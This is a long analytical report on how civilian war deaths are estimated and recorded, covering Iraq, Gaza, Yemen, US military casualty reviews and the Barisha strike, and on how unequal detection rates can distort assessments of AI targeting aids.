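Together the lists include 800 different people (600 + 500 − 300), so 200 of the dead are on neither. Statisticians call the method capture-recapture, because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many of the next catch are marked.

The sum assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a person in the obituaries is no more and no less likely than anyone else to be on the hospital list. In war this is often false. A man from a well-connected city family is likelier to reach a hospital and also likelier to get an obituary, while a farmer in a cut-off district may get neither. The lists then share more names than they would by chance, and the estimate comes out too low. In each row of this invented example, 1,000 people have really died:

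| How the lists are related | Names on both | Estimated total | On neither list, by the estimate | On neither list, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 300 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| People on one are likelier to be on the other | 400 | 750 | 50 | 300 |
| People on one are less likely to be on the other | 200 | 1,500 | 600 | 100 |

The result in the last row could happen if families mostly reported deaths that the hospitals had missed. Careless matching has a similar effect. If a clerk doesn't notice that two spellings belong to the same person, the overlap shrinks and the estimate grows.

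With three lists, researchers can allow for links between some of them, but they have to choose which. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* used three lists from activists and doctors that together named 69 people killed by the end of February 2019. Assuming the lists were independent, the researchers estimated that two deaths were on no list. When they allowed one list to be linked to each of the others, they estimated 16, with a range from three to 127. Their final estimate was six, an average across the models weighted by how well each fitted.

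### Iraq, 2003 to 2006

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Estimates of the deaths up to June 2006 already ranged from 47,668 to 601,027 when the Iraq Family Health Survey Study Group published *Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006* (2008), which gave a figure between the two.

| | Method | Violent deaths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | Incidents, mainly from media reports; civilians only | 47,668 |
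| Iraq Family Health Survey | 9,345 households in 971 places | 151,000 (104,000–223,000) |
| 2006 Lancet survey | 1,849 households in 47 places | 601,027 (426,369–793,663) |

Iraq Body Count tallies deaths mostly from news reports, supplemented by records from morgues, hospitals, aid groups and the US military. Its figure is low partly because journalists miss deaths and partly because it leaves out combatants, whom both surveys include.

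The highest figure comes from *The Human Cost of the War in Iraq*, a report by Burnham, Doocy and colleagues on a survey they published in the medical journal The Lancet. Iraqi doctors went to 50 places, picked a starting house at random in each, and interviewed that household and the 39 nearest to it. The team later dropped three places because of a mix-up over locations. The remaining households reported 300 violent deaths after the invasion, so each death represented about 2,000 in the estimate.

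Burnham and colleagues argued that morgue tallies and news reports cannot measure deaths across a whole country. They also had evidence that the families were telling the truth. Families produced a death certificate 92 percent of the time when interviewers asked to see one. For the first year and a half of the war, the new survey gave an estimate of about 112,000 deaths above the normal rate, close to the team's estimate of 100,000 from a smaller survey in 2004.

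The agreement with the 2004 survey is weaker support than it looks. When Spagat recalculated violent deaths from that survey, the 95 percent interval ran from 65,000 to 640,000, which almost any later result would have fit. The death certificates are also hard to reconcile with morgue tallies. If 92 percent of families across Iraq had certificates, officials must have issued around 550,000 for violent deaths, far more than any tally showed. That is possible, because officials kept issuing certificates during the war while the tallying suffered, as Hagopian noted in *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*.

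Other critics argued that the sampling had a "main-street bias" because the doctors began from main streets, where people are more exposed to violence than on side streets. Spagat also noticed that one place listed 24 violent deaths in July 2006, after the period the survey was supposed to cover. Those 24 deaths add about 50,000 to the national estimate.

The most damaging criticism concerned openness. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Gilbert Burnham for refusing to disclose essential facts about the survey's methods. His university, Johns Hopkins, suspended him because, Spagat writes, he had collected information that identified the people interviewed after promising an ethics board that he would not. Spagat also points to evidence of fabricated data, which the university did not investigate. Spagat is a long-standing critic of the survey and is not neutral,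 but the censure came from a professional body whose ordinary questions Burnham had not answered.

The Iraq Family Health Survey was much larger. The Iraqi government ran it with the World Health Organization, and interviewers visited households in nearly 1,000 neighbourhoods and villages, according to WHO's *New study estimates 151 000 violent Iraqi deaths since 2003 invasion* (2008). A WHO official said the survey's estimate was three times Iraq Body Count's and about a quarter of the 2006 survey's, according to UN News' *151,000 Iraqis died violent deaths in three years after 2003 invasion* (2008). The two surveys' uncertainty intervals do not overlap, so chance in the selection of households is unlikely to explain the gap.

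The figure of 151,000 includes two upward adjustments by the study group. Some places were too dangerous to visit, and the group assumed that those in Baghdad had been about four times as violent as the neighbourhoods it visited there. It chose that ratio to match the pattern in Iraq Body Count's data, so the survey is not fully independent of the media count. It then multiplied the result by more than 1.6, because a check on the ages of the dead suggested that families had reported only 62 percent of deaths. The group warned that this check works only for a stable population, which Iraq did not have.

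Together these adjustments roughly doubled the survey's estimate. Without them it would have been about 75,000, much closer to Iraq Body Count's figure than a ratio of three to one suggests. Spagat thinks dropping both adjustments would probably go too far, though he finds the case for the first much stronger than the case for the second. When he added combatants to Iraq Body Count's figures, the totals fell in the middle of the range of the surveys he considers sound.

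On this evidence, the estimate of 600,000 violent deaths by mid-2006 is very hard to defend. Where the true number falls between the other estimates is much less clear, because that depends on how many deaths the families in the larger survey did not report.

### Gaza since 2023

The Gaza Health Ministry's total had reached 74,377 by mid-October 2026, according to WAFA's *Gaza death toll rises to 74,377 as Israeli aggression continues* (2026). The ministry has published names that Israel, which holds Gaza's population registry, could check. This makes it hard to sustain the long-standing criticism that the ministry inflates its figures because it belongs to a Hamas-run government. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* cites several recent studies that looked for systematic over-reporting and did not find it. Spagat, who has examined the lists, says that their quality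 dipped from late 2023 through much of 2024 and later recovered. By his account, the ministry was strict enough to remove hundreds of children from the list despite strong evidence on social media that they had died violently.

There is better evidence that the list is incomplete. Airwars collected victims' names from public sources in the first three weeks of the war and found 75 percent of them on the ministry's list. A later study, *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, covered the first nine months and found only 54 percent of such names there (1,721 of 3,190). The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the researchers gathered names in different ways, but they suggest that the ministry became less likely to record a death as the health system broke down.

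In 2025, epidemiologists at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine published in The Lancet the first major attempt to estimate how many deaths the ministry's count had missed. They compared hospital morgue records, an online survey in which families reported deaths, and obituaries on social media. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries by the end of June 2024, when the ministry had reported 37,877.

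The ministry's figure was 41 percent below the estimate, so the estimate was 70 percent above the ministry's figure. Many readers got this wrong. A news report carried by Virgin Radio Dubai, for example, put the estimate about 41 percent above the ministry's figure. UN Women's *Invisible No More* (2025) does the calculation correctly. If the ministry recorded 59 percent of deaths, its total has to be multiplied by 1/0.59, or 1.69. UN Women also applied this multiplier to the ministry's figures for March 2025, which assumes that the ministry was still missing the same share of deaths nine months later.

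Some critics of the LSHTM estimate objected mainly to its politics. An Emory University doctor told JNS that it was "classic data torturing" and full of anti-Israel opinion. Spagat and colleagues made a more useful objection, that the ministry itself produced two of the three lists. They added that several plausible ways of modelling the links between the lists gave intervals stretching from 47,457 to 88,332. It is unclear which way such links would bias the estimate. It would be too high if families used the online survey mainly for deaths that hospitals had missed, and too low if isolated families were missing from all three lists. But even the lowest figure in that range is well above the ministry's count of 37,877.

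Spagat and colleagues instead used a household survey that did not rely on the ministry. Between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, interviewers from a Palestinian research centre visited 200 places in central and southern Gaza. They could not enter the north, Gaza City or Rafah, so they interviewed people who had fled from there to camps and shelters. Only 58 of the 2,058 households they approached refused. The survey produced an estimate of 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95 percent interval from 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure for the same period was 49,090, or 35 percent lower. Women, children and people over 64 made up 56 percent of the deaths in the survey and 54 percent on the ministry's list, so the ministry does not seem to be missing one group much more than another.

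The survey's death toll could easily be too low, because the survey leaves out families with no survivors and counts an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. The researchers also estimated that there were 8,540 more deaths than usual from disease and other non-violent causes. Some widely repeated projections had put such deaths far higher, at four times the number of violent deaths.

In a 2026 letter to the journal that published the survey, the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin argue that it could be badly wrong in the other direction. One team of interviewers recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths while covering a small fraction of the households, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*. Location data from the interviewers' devices suggest that teams strayed outside their areas,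 overlapped, and kept to homes along main roads, according to Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*.

Spagat and colleagues had already looked into the interview team that recorded the many deaths. It had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families, and its interviews looked the same whether or not a supervisor was present. Without that team's data, the estimate falls sharply to 64,100 but remains well above the ministry's 49,090.

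Spagat has made the same complaint about main roads against the Iraq surveys. It has less force in Gaza, because 130 of the 200 places were camps and shelters for displaced people, and where a family's tent stands has little to do with how dangerous its old street was. The overlapping areas are harder to dismiss, because the survey's margins of error were calculated on the assumption that the teams followed the plan.

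DellaPergola and Zlochin also worry that families who had split up could report the same death twice. Spagat had answered a version of this in 2025, writing that with roughly 400,000 households in Gaza, there is almost no chance that interviewers would pick both halves of the same family. He is right, but a family that has split in two still has two chances of being picked, so if bereaved families split up more often than others, the survey will include too many of them. Nobody has shown that they do, and the size of the effect is unknown.

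The critics also note that the survey's number of prisoners does not match other figures on detention. Spagat suggested that some families may believe or hope that a dead relative is in prison, in which case the survey has missed deaths.

A survey and a comparison of lists, which have different weaknesses, both indicate that the ministry recorded about 60 to 65 percent of violent deaths. The exact share is debatable, but the ministry's total could be inflated only if both studies were wrong by a wide margin in the same direction.

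Israeli officials may privately accept the ministry's total. In January 2026 Haaretz reported that the army had accepted the ministry's estimate of about 71,000 deaths, and Reuters (2026) described Israeli media reports, citing senior officers, that the army accepted a figure of around 70,000. An army spokesman responded that the reports "do not reflect official data" but gave no other number (The New Arab, *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*, 2026). Haaretz's sources said the army was still working out how many of the dead it considered fighters.

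### From total deaths to single strikes

To compare strikes that used an AI decision aid with those that did not, investigators have to know which strike killed each person, but the methods that best estimate total deaths are poor at linking deaths to particular strikes.

Common Dreams (2008) reported that the Iraq Family Health Survey did not investigate who had caused the deaths. Burnham and colleagues did ask families, who blamed the US-led coalition for 31 percent of the violent deaths and other parties for 24 percent, and did not know who was responsible for the remaining 45 percent. The researchers had no independent way to check these answers. Air strikes accounted for 40 deaths in the whole sample, too few to divide up by how the pilots chose their targets. In Gaza, Spagat and colleagues did not ask where each person had died.

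The ministry's published list identifies the victims but not the strikes that killed them. Even the old paper form might not have helped much, since the place of death for someone who dies in an emergency room is the hospital. Estimates from overlapping lists are even more limited, because the 200 people on neither list in the earlier example have no names, dates or addresses that could link them to a strike.

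Casualty recorders such as Airwars tie deaths to a time and a place, so their data are the natural starting point for a comparison. They still have to match each incident to something the armed force did. Airwars calls a location exact only if images prove it, and official strike reports are often vague. The coalition that fought ISIS in Iraq and Syria generally named only the largest town in the province. It also used "strike" for both one bomb on one vehicle and dozens of weapons dropped on a compound, so a figure for deaths per strike may combine very different events. Some Iraq Body Count entries are monthly morgue totals that are not linked to any incident.

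Even an exact death toll would not show how many people were killed in strikes that an AI aid influenced. Suppose that exactly 75,200 people died violently in Gaza, that air strikes killed all of them, and that an AI aid influenced half of the strikes. The AI-influenced strikes could have killed 20,000 people or 55,000, and the total would be the same.

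## Why each reporter may count too few or too many

A record that links deaths to a particular strike starts with reports, which may come from the pilot's unit, the armed group that holds the town, a hospital clerk, a victim's brother, a researcher reading social media and a newspaper correspondent. Each source knows only part of what happened, and each stands to gain or lose something by reporting a civilian death.

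### What the reporters can see and what they stand to gain

A military force that drops a bomb knows when and where the bomb fell, what type it was and why the target was chosen, but it knows much less about who was inside the building. Azmat Khan of the New York Times, whose articles are reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, spent five years visiting bombed sites in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. She found that overhead video often missed people under roofs, trees and the tarpaulins that shade market stalls.

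A force also has reasons not to investigate civilian deaths thoroughly. These deaths bring criticism at home, and Central Command's spokesman Bill Urban told the Times that they help the enemy recruit. An analyst who filmed strikes said that when superiors knew they had hit a bad target, they would order the cameras pointed elsewhere. But commanders who want fewer accidents need to know about past ones. A force also gains little by inventing civilian victims, so its admission of a death is strong evidence that the death occurred.

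The armed group under attack has the opposite interest, because dead civilians make good propaganda and a group can pass off its dead fighters as civilians. The Islamic State (ISIS) often sent its media agency to film bombed houses. But a group with a motive to exaggerate can still report deaths accurately. In January 2017 the agency filmed rescuers carrying bodies out of houses in Zerai, a neighbourhood of Mosul, and the Pentagon admitted those deaths more than three years later. When US aircraft bombed the Yemeni port of Ras Isa in April 2025, the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of northern Yemen, announced 80 deaths, according to the Wikipedia article *March–May 2025 United States attacks in Yemen*. The Pentagon later accepted the same number.

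Local authorities learn of deaths when bodies reach a morgue or relatives come to an office. How eager they are to report those deaths depends on which side they are on. An Iraqi general or his delegate approved every coalition air strike in Iraq, according to Renner's *Response to The New York Times’ “Civilian Casualty Files”*, a reply to Khan by a professor at the US Air War College. The Iraqi government therefore shared responsibility for the civilians they killed. The government gave no help to Qusay Saad, whose wife and two youngest children died under a building in East Mosul. His family paid for the digging and recovered the bodies two months later. In the Afghan village of Barang, people had so little contact with the state that when Khan asked for death certificates, they asked her where to get them.

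Families know best who was in the house and what the dead did for a living, but they often can't tell whose aircraft dropped the bomb or what the neighbours were storing. A family may exaggerate in the hope of compensation, or hide the fact that a son had joined an armed group. Khan's findings give little support to either suspicion. The military's files recorded fewer than a dozen payments to victims, and many people in Barang admitted having relatives in the Taliban. Some strikes leave few relatives to report the deaths. One in Mosul in March 2016 killed all 21 people at a family dinner.

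Casualty recorders such as Airwars compare many accounts of the same incident but rarely visit the site. They exist to document harm, and many campaign against it, which could make them too ready to believe a report. But their influence depends on being right, and they publish their sources for each incident so that others can check them. In the first months of the 2017 battle for Raqqa, local accounts blamed the US-led coalition for more than 1,900 civilian deaths. Airwars rated less than 40 percent of those deaths as "fair", its grade for credible reports, according to Oakford (2017), who covered the battle for Airwars and Foreign Policy.

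Journalists can walk through the rubble, check identity papers and talk to the neighbours. But they go where they can get in and where they expect a story, and reporting deaths that an army has denied wins more attention than confirming its figures. The places they visit are therefore not a fair sample. They can also undercount, as when Khan left the wives and children of ISIS fighters out of her comparison with the military's tolls because their details were hard to verify.

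### How a report becomes an official number

The US military publishes more about its own counting than almost any other force. Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, the edition covering 2025, describes a procedure that the Pentagon standardised in December 2023:

1. A report arrives from a military unit, an aircrew, the press, social media, an aid group or a member of the public. Staff check that it gives a date, a time and a specific place, and some indication that US forces harmed someone. If it doesn't, they are supposed to go back to the sender where that is practicable.
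2. They search the records of US operations around that time and place. If nothing matches, they can recommend that the command drop the case.
3. If something does match, people who had no direct part in the strike collect the evidence. They use planning files, surveillance video, intelligence, news reports and material from aid groups. They may interview witnesses or visit the site, but the procedure doesn't require it.
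4. They decide whether it is "more likely than not" that US forces killed or injured a civilian.
5. A commander approves the result, sends it back or orders a fuller investigation. New information can reopen the case.

As written, the test in the fourth step is lenient. A report passes if there is evidence that US forces harmed civilians and that evidence is at least as strong as the evidence that they did not. But a report that doesn't pass adds nothing to the annual total, whether the staff disproved it, could not identify the location or have not finished reviewing it.

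Suppose the staff receive 100 reports of one death each, and each report has a 40 percent chance of being true, given the evidence. Then about 40 people have died, but the official count is zero. If the chance is 60 percent, about 60 people have died, but the official count is 100. So the rule can produce an overcount as well as an undercount. Undercounts are more likely in practice, because the evidence is weakest in places that investigators can't or don't visit.

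Old cases that reviewers reopened show how much a visit matters. In the 2025 edition, the Pentagon accepted that a ground operation at Al Baghdadi in Iraq had killed eight civilians in January 2018. Investigators had interviewed witnesses and gone to the site. The Pentagon also added a teenage boy to the two deaths it had already admitted from an April 2018 air strike near El Burr in Somalia. Civil society groups had sent new information, and staff then examined the strike video with new methods and conducted more interviews.

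The US military closes many reports of civilian harm before investigating who died, because it cannot match them to an operation. Africa Command closed five reports in 2024, four of them because it could not link them to any US strike, according to the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025). Those four may have described another party's strikes, or they may have described US strikes but given the wrong date.

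### What the New York Times found in the files

The Times sued for reviews that the military carried out under an earlier version of this procedure during the war against ISIS, and published its findings in December 2021. It obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of air strikes in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018. In these, reviewers judged 216 reports credible, about one in six. They visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Urban, the spokesman, said investigators might be unable to reach a site in hostile territory.

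More than half of the rejected reports were rejected because the staff found no matching strike, or found several and could not tell which one the report described. Another quarter or so lacked details such as an exact location. Khan found that many strike logs were incomplete or wrong, and the coalition often knew it, so these were weak reasons to reject a report. Staff also searched the wrong place in some cases. After reports that a bomb had hit a funeral in West Mosul, an officer looked for strikes near the closest cemetery, found none and closed the case. The bomb had killed 11 people outside the dead man's home, where his tribe had gathered to mourn.

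When reviewers did examine video, they often had very little of it. After a strike in Zerai killed sixteen people, reviewers rejected the report because the 82 seconds of footage taken afterward showed no dead civilians. Rescuers often wait before approaching a bombed house because they fear a second bomb, so a short clip can end before anyone carries out a body.

The death tolls in accepted reports could also be far too low. The military concluded that between seven and 24 civilians might have died in its July 2016 bombing of Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet. Khan went there and documented more than 120 deaths. About 37 percent of the accepted reports had begun with journalists or aid groups investigating on the ground, and in those cases the official toll roughly matched theirs. In the other accepted cases, Khan's count was nearly double the military's.

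For anyone testing an AI aid, the most important finding is that the military identified misidentification in a smaller share of cases than the Times did. Misidentification played a part in only 4 percent of the cases in the military's files. At the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Larry Lewis, who later co-wrote the CNA study of AI and civilian harm, had predicted this gap in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Pentagon study. He and a colleague argued that, with few troops on the ground, the military would systematically undercount the people it had mistaken for fighters. A reviewer who studies the same video as the crew is likely to repeat the crew's mistake.

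By contrast, a passer-by who walks into view while the missile is in the air is easy to see afterwards. Such cases made up more than half of those the military accepted, but only 10 percent of the casualties it acknowledged. If software stopped crews from mistaking farmers for fighters, much of the harm it prevented would be of the kind least likely to appear in this record.

The Times did not choose its sites at random. It visited 60 where the military had accepted the report and about three dozen where it had rejected the report or not yet assessed it. Its work proves that reviewers wrongly rejected some reports, but it can't show what share of the roughly 1,100 rejections were wrong. The official total for the war later reached 1,437 civilian deaths, while Airwars put the number between 8,192 and 13,243, according to Responsible Statecraft (2022). The Airwars range is nearly six to about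 nine times the official total.

### The military's case against outside counts

Samuel Oakford reported that the coalition killed at least 860 civilians in Raqqa between early June and late August 2017. He criticised Stephen Townsend, the American general who commanded the coalition during the assault, for playing the deaths down. Townsend thought such figures were badly inflated. In *Response to Samuel Oakford on ForeignPolicy.com*, which Airwars published unedited, he argued that outside groups often relied on scant information "phoned-in or posted by questionable sources", and that their claims helped ISIS keep its hold on civilians. He also argued that only the coalition could carry out a detailed assessment.

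His strongest point is that the coalition has its own flight records and video, while a witness on the ground often can't tell one air force from another. Russian aircraft were also killing civilians south of Raqqa that summer, so an outside recorder may blame the coalition for someone else's bomb.

The numbers in the letter are less persuasive. Of 270 Airwars reports, Townsend wrote, the coalition had found 258 "non-credible":

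| Reason | Reports |
|---|---|
| The coalition had no record of a strike nearby | 119 |
| The date or place was too vague to assess | 60 |
| The evidence was insufficient, or the assessment was unfinished | 79 |

In 179 of these cases, reviewers stopped before weighing evidence about who had died. The 119 rejections depend on the coalition's logs, which Khan later found unreliable. The last row includes reports that nobody had finished assessing, which Townsend counted as failures too.

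He also calculated that 0.32 percent of the coalition's 51,038 engagements (roughly 160) had led to a credible report of civilian casualties, and 2.29 percent (roughly 1,170) to any report at all. The sevenfold difference comes entirely from which reports the coalition believed, so the lower rate can't show that it was right to disbelieve the rest. Renner makes a similar argument when he compares the 216 accepted reports with the more than 118,000 bombs and missiles used. He is right that a count of accidents means little without the number of weapons used. But the 216 come from fewer than half of the assessments, and dividing by the number of weapons doesn't correct for deaths left out of the count.

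Airwars replied briefly to the letter, writing that it disagreed with much of the analysis but saw public value in printing it. Oakford's original article had already answered some of the objections. A "fair" grade in this campaign required two reliable sources, but also that no source blamed anyone else and that the coalition had acknowledged striking nearby that day. Oakford also pointed to a backlog. Airwars had sent the coalition 101 alleged incidents in Raqqa for June alone, and the coalition had finished assessing only three from the whole battle. Townsend had called one bombing of a school near Raqqa "a clean strike" before his staff finished reviewing it. UN investigators later found that it might have been among the deadliest strikes of the campaign for civilians.

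Oakford also points out that Airwars's estimate of civilian deaths in Raqqa fell by 33 percent from June to July, while the number of munitions the coalition fired fell by 32 percent. This match is weaker evidence than it seems that Airwars was measuring something real, because a report could be "fair" only if the coalition had acknowledged a strike nearby. Fewer strikes would therefore have produced fewer "fair" reports anyway.

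One incident in East Mosul suggests that Airwars and the military could both be wrong about the same strike. Airwars reported that a strike on an electricity substation in April 2015 had killed dozens of civilian rescuers. The military rejected the report, partly because a witness said that the third bomb fell a quarter of an hour after the second and failed to explode, which did not match military records. After Khan visited the site and reported at least 18 deaths, the military accepted that the strike had killed civilians, though Airwars's sources may have overstated the number.

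### Yemen in 2025

From 15 March to 6 May 2025 the United States bombed the Houthis in Yemen. The Department of War has accepted that three of its strikes killed a total of 153 civilians: five in Sanaa on 6 April, 80 at Ras Isa on 17 April and 68 at Saada on 28 April. The total is slightly uncertain because the annual report's table gives 68 dead and 47 injured at Saada, while its text reverses the two numbers. If the text is correct, the total is 132.

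Three other organisations have published higher counts of the same campaign:

| | Basis | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Three accepted strikes | 153 |
| Mwatana for Human Rights | Visits to several sites and interviews in Yemen | 208 |
| Airwars | Public reports of at least 30 incidents | At least 224 |
| Yemen Data Project | A database of air strikes | At least 238 |

The Airwars figure comes from *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026). A larger Airwars figure, at least 258, covers earlier US strikes in Yemen, from 2002 to the start of this campaign (Middle East Eye, 2025).

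The Pentagon and Airwars nearly agree on the number of deaths from the strikes in Sanaa and Ras Isa. Airwars first counted three or four deaths in Sanaa, fewer than the Pentagon, and at least 84 at Ras Isa. Most of the 71-death gap between their totals therefore probably comes from incidents that the Pentagon had not accepted. In February 2026 the Pentagon was still assessing 15 of them, and each adds no deaths to its total unless the Pentagon accepts it. The decisions may take a while, since the administration has cut funding for civilian protection work.

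The agreement between the Pentagon and Airwars on Ras Isa is only limited confirmation, because both could be repeating the same local sources. Airwars referred all three accepted strikes to the military, whose staff visited none of the sites and interviewed no witnesses. They relied on intelligence, imagery and public reports, and arrived at the number the Houthis had announced. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) is a better check, because its researchers went to several of the sites and interviewed 59 survivors, relatives and other witnesses about this campaign and the one before it. Their lower figure suggests that Airwars may have counted somewhat too many, but it is still well above 153.

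News agencies compared the 153 civilian deaths reported for 2025 with the official figure of two for 2024 (Singh and Ali, 2026, *US military operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, official says*). The official 2024 count consisted of a man killed in an air strike in Iraq and a child who died outside combat, at a US weapons range in Syria. The Department of Defense had accepted no civilian deaths in Yemen for 2024, although US aircraft had bombed the Houthis for most of that year and eight reports were awaiting assessment.

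Civilian deaths in Yemen certainly rose in 2025, but the size of the rise depends on who counted the earlier campaign. Yemen Data Project recorded 21 deaths in that campaign, between January 2024 and January 2025, so by its count the toll grew elevenfold. Mwatana recorded five, which makes the increase about fortyfold. The official count was zero, so we can't use it to calculate how many times higher the 2025 toll was.

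### When the disagreement is about definitions

Better evidence could settle how many people died at Ras Isa, but not how many civilians have died in US attacks on boats. Since September 2025, US forces have been destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the government accuses of carrying drugs. By August 2026 they had killed more than 200 people, according to Singh and Ali. The Pentagon reports zero civilian casualties from these attacks in 2025. Annie Shiel of the Center for Civilians in Conflict says the United States killed over 100 civilians in them that year, by its own count (Responsible Statecraft, *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year*, 2026).

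Both sides accept that the people on the boats are dead, but they disagree about whether the dead count as civilian casualties. Even perfect video of every boat would not settle that. The government calls them "narco-terrorists", and the Pentagon's definition of a civilian casualty excludes civilians who have lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. Shiel responds that they were merely accused of a crime, outside any armed conflict.

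The Pentagon's annual total includes only harm from weapons that US forces operated, a rule that is easy to overlook. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in an attack that the American military had planned. As many as 70 civilians died. The present rule would exclude those deaths from the American total. The same would happen if one country's software proposed a target and an ally's aircraft bombed it.

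Loose use of the word "strike" affects the Yemen figures too. Yemen Data Project counts 339 American strikes in the 2025 campaign, while Airwars cites a figure of more than 1,000. Their death tolls differ by only 14, but Yemen Data Project's figures give about 70 deaths per 100 strikes and those from Airwars give at most 22. An analyst who used one source for the period before an AI aid was introduced and the other for the period after could therefore find a threefold change in deaths per strike that never happened.

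### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat was travelling home from an olive press in a van with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right hand. Shabibi is so far the only source for Maven's part in the attack.

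The military had some reason to fear the van, which was approaching American troops at night, past a junction where they had just fought other men. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said that it had shown hostile intent, and the official account was that the men had ignored warning shots. But NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes details in a confidential assessment from June 2020 that undermine this account. An aircraft fired the warning shots across the unlit road 15 to 20 metres ahead of the van. At only 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to understand and stop.

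The rest of the evidence that the men were fighters was also thin. An official had at first said that the van fired on the helicopters, but by 2020 the military had dropped that claim. A pilot believed he had seen weapons explode inside the van, but the reviewers could not establish what the explosion was. The military found no weapons, according to NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020). An analyst recommended a secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants. In 2023 Central Command said it had no record of anyone writing one.

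The reviewers doubted the witnesses NPR had interviewed, but apparently never contacted Barakat, who has receipts showing that he was taking olives to be pressed in the days before the strike. Central Command said it had ordered no formal investigation because it considered the allegations "not credible". That reasoning is circular, since a formal investigation might have supplied the evidence the allegations lacked. Based on the public evidence, the three men were probably civilians.

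The Pentagon did open a second review. In late July 2024, Central Command said the review was nearly complete and would make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). Shabibi writes that the results were never published.

Ryan Goodman, a former legal adviser to the Pentagon, told NPR that the 2020 assessment dealt mainly with whether the troops had acted reasonably given what they knew. A count of harmful errors must also include deaths where troops acted reasonably but killed the wrong people. In the official record, the Barisha strike killed two enemy combatants, so it does not count as an error. An analyst who used that record to judge Maven would credit the software with spotting a threat that people had overlooked.

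## When undercounting hides or invents an improvement

If the official record is wrong about the van at Barisha, that one error among thousands of strikes hardly affects a comparison of strikes with and without an AI aid. Such errors distort the comparison when they are more common in one group than in the other.

Leaving false reports aside for now, the number of harmful strikes on record is the true number multiplied by the detection probability. Dividing the recorded rate with the aid by the recorded rate without it therefore gives:

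observed rate ratio = true rate ratio × (detection probability with the aid ÷ detection probability without it)

If harmful strikes are undercounted equally with and without the aid, the undercount cancels out, because the part in brackets is then 1. This holds on average even if investigators catch only 6 percent of harmful strikes in both cases, though chance matters more when so few are counted. In the two invented examples below, the probabilities differ. Each force carries out 1,000 strikes without the aid and 1,000 with it.

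| | Harmful strikes in truth | Detection probability | Harmful strikes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force A, without the aid | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Force A, with the aid | 200 | 42% | 84 |
| Force B, without the aid | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Force B, with the aid | 150 | 60% | 90 |

Force A's record shows a 30 percent fall in harmful strikes, but the actual number did not fall. In Force B, the aid prevents a quarter of the harmful strikes, but better video helps investigators find more of the rest. Its record therefore shows a rise of about 12 percent in harmful strikes, and its commanders might drop software that saves lives. Nobody could discover either mistake from the recorded numbers alone.

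### Adding false reports

Records can also list a strike as harmful when it hurt no civilian. In 2016 the Obama administration argued that militants' misleading reports sometimes ended up in outside counts, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Civilian Casualty Toll in ISIS War a Fraction of Independent Estimates*. If the false-report rate is the share of harmless strikes that the record wrongly lists as harmful, then:

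recorded rate = (harmful share × detection probability) + (harmless share × false-report rate)

Suppose an aid halves harmful strikes from 200 to 100 per thousand. With or without the aid, investigators identify 60 percent of harmful strikes and wrongly list 5 percent of harmless ones as harmful. They would then record 160 harmful strikes without the aid (120 real and 40 false) and 105 with it (60 real and 45 false). The ratio of harmful strikes with the aid to those without it would appear to be 0.66, when it is actually 0.50. The false reports hide about a third of the improvement, even though the error rates are the same in both cases. Most strikes are harmless, so the number of false reports hardly changes when the aid prevents harm.

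A drop in false reports can also look like a drop in harm. If there are 200 harmful strikes on each side of the comparison but the false-report rate falls from 5 to 1 percent, perhaps because an armed group has lost its media office, the recorded total drops from 160 to 128. This is mainly a problem for outside counts, since armed forces seldom admit to deaths they didn't cause.

### How large a shift would cancel the benefit

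When an advocate reports a 30 percent fall in harmful strikes, a sceptic can ask for evidence that detection didn't also fall by 30 percent, for instance from 60 percent to 42 percent. A drop that large would account for the entire reported improvement. If the claimed fall is only 10 percent, a drop in detection from 60 percent to 54 percent would account for it.

VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, proved a version of this test that also covers false reports. If the record shows a ratio of 0.70 but the true rates are equal, then either the detection probability or the false-report rate must have fallen by at least 30 percent. This is because the observed ratio is then a weighted average of the change in detection and the change in false reports, so it can't be lower than both. An advocate who can show that neither fell that far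 has shown that the record's errors do not explain the whole improvement. The two sets of strikes may still differ in other ways, which VanderWeele and Li assume the analyst has dealt with separately.

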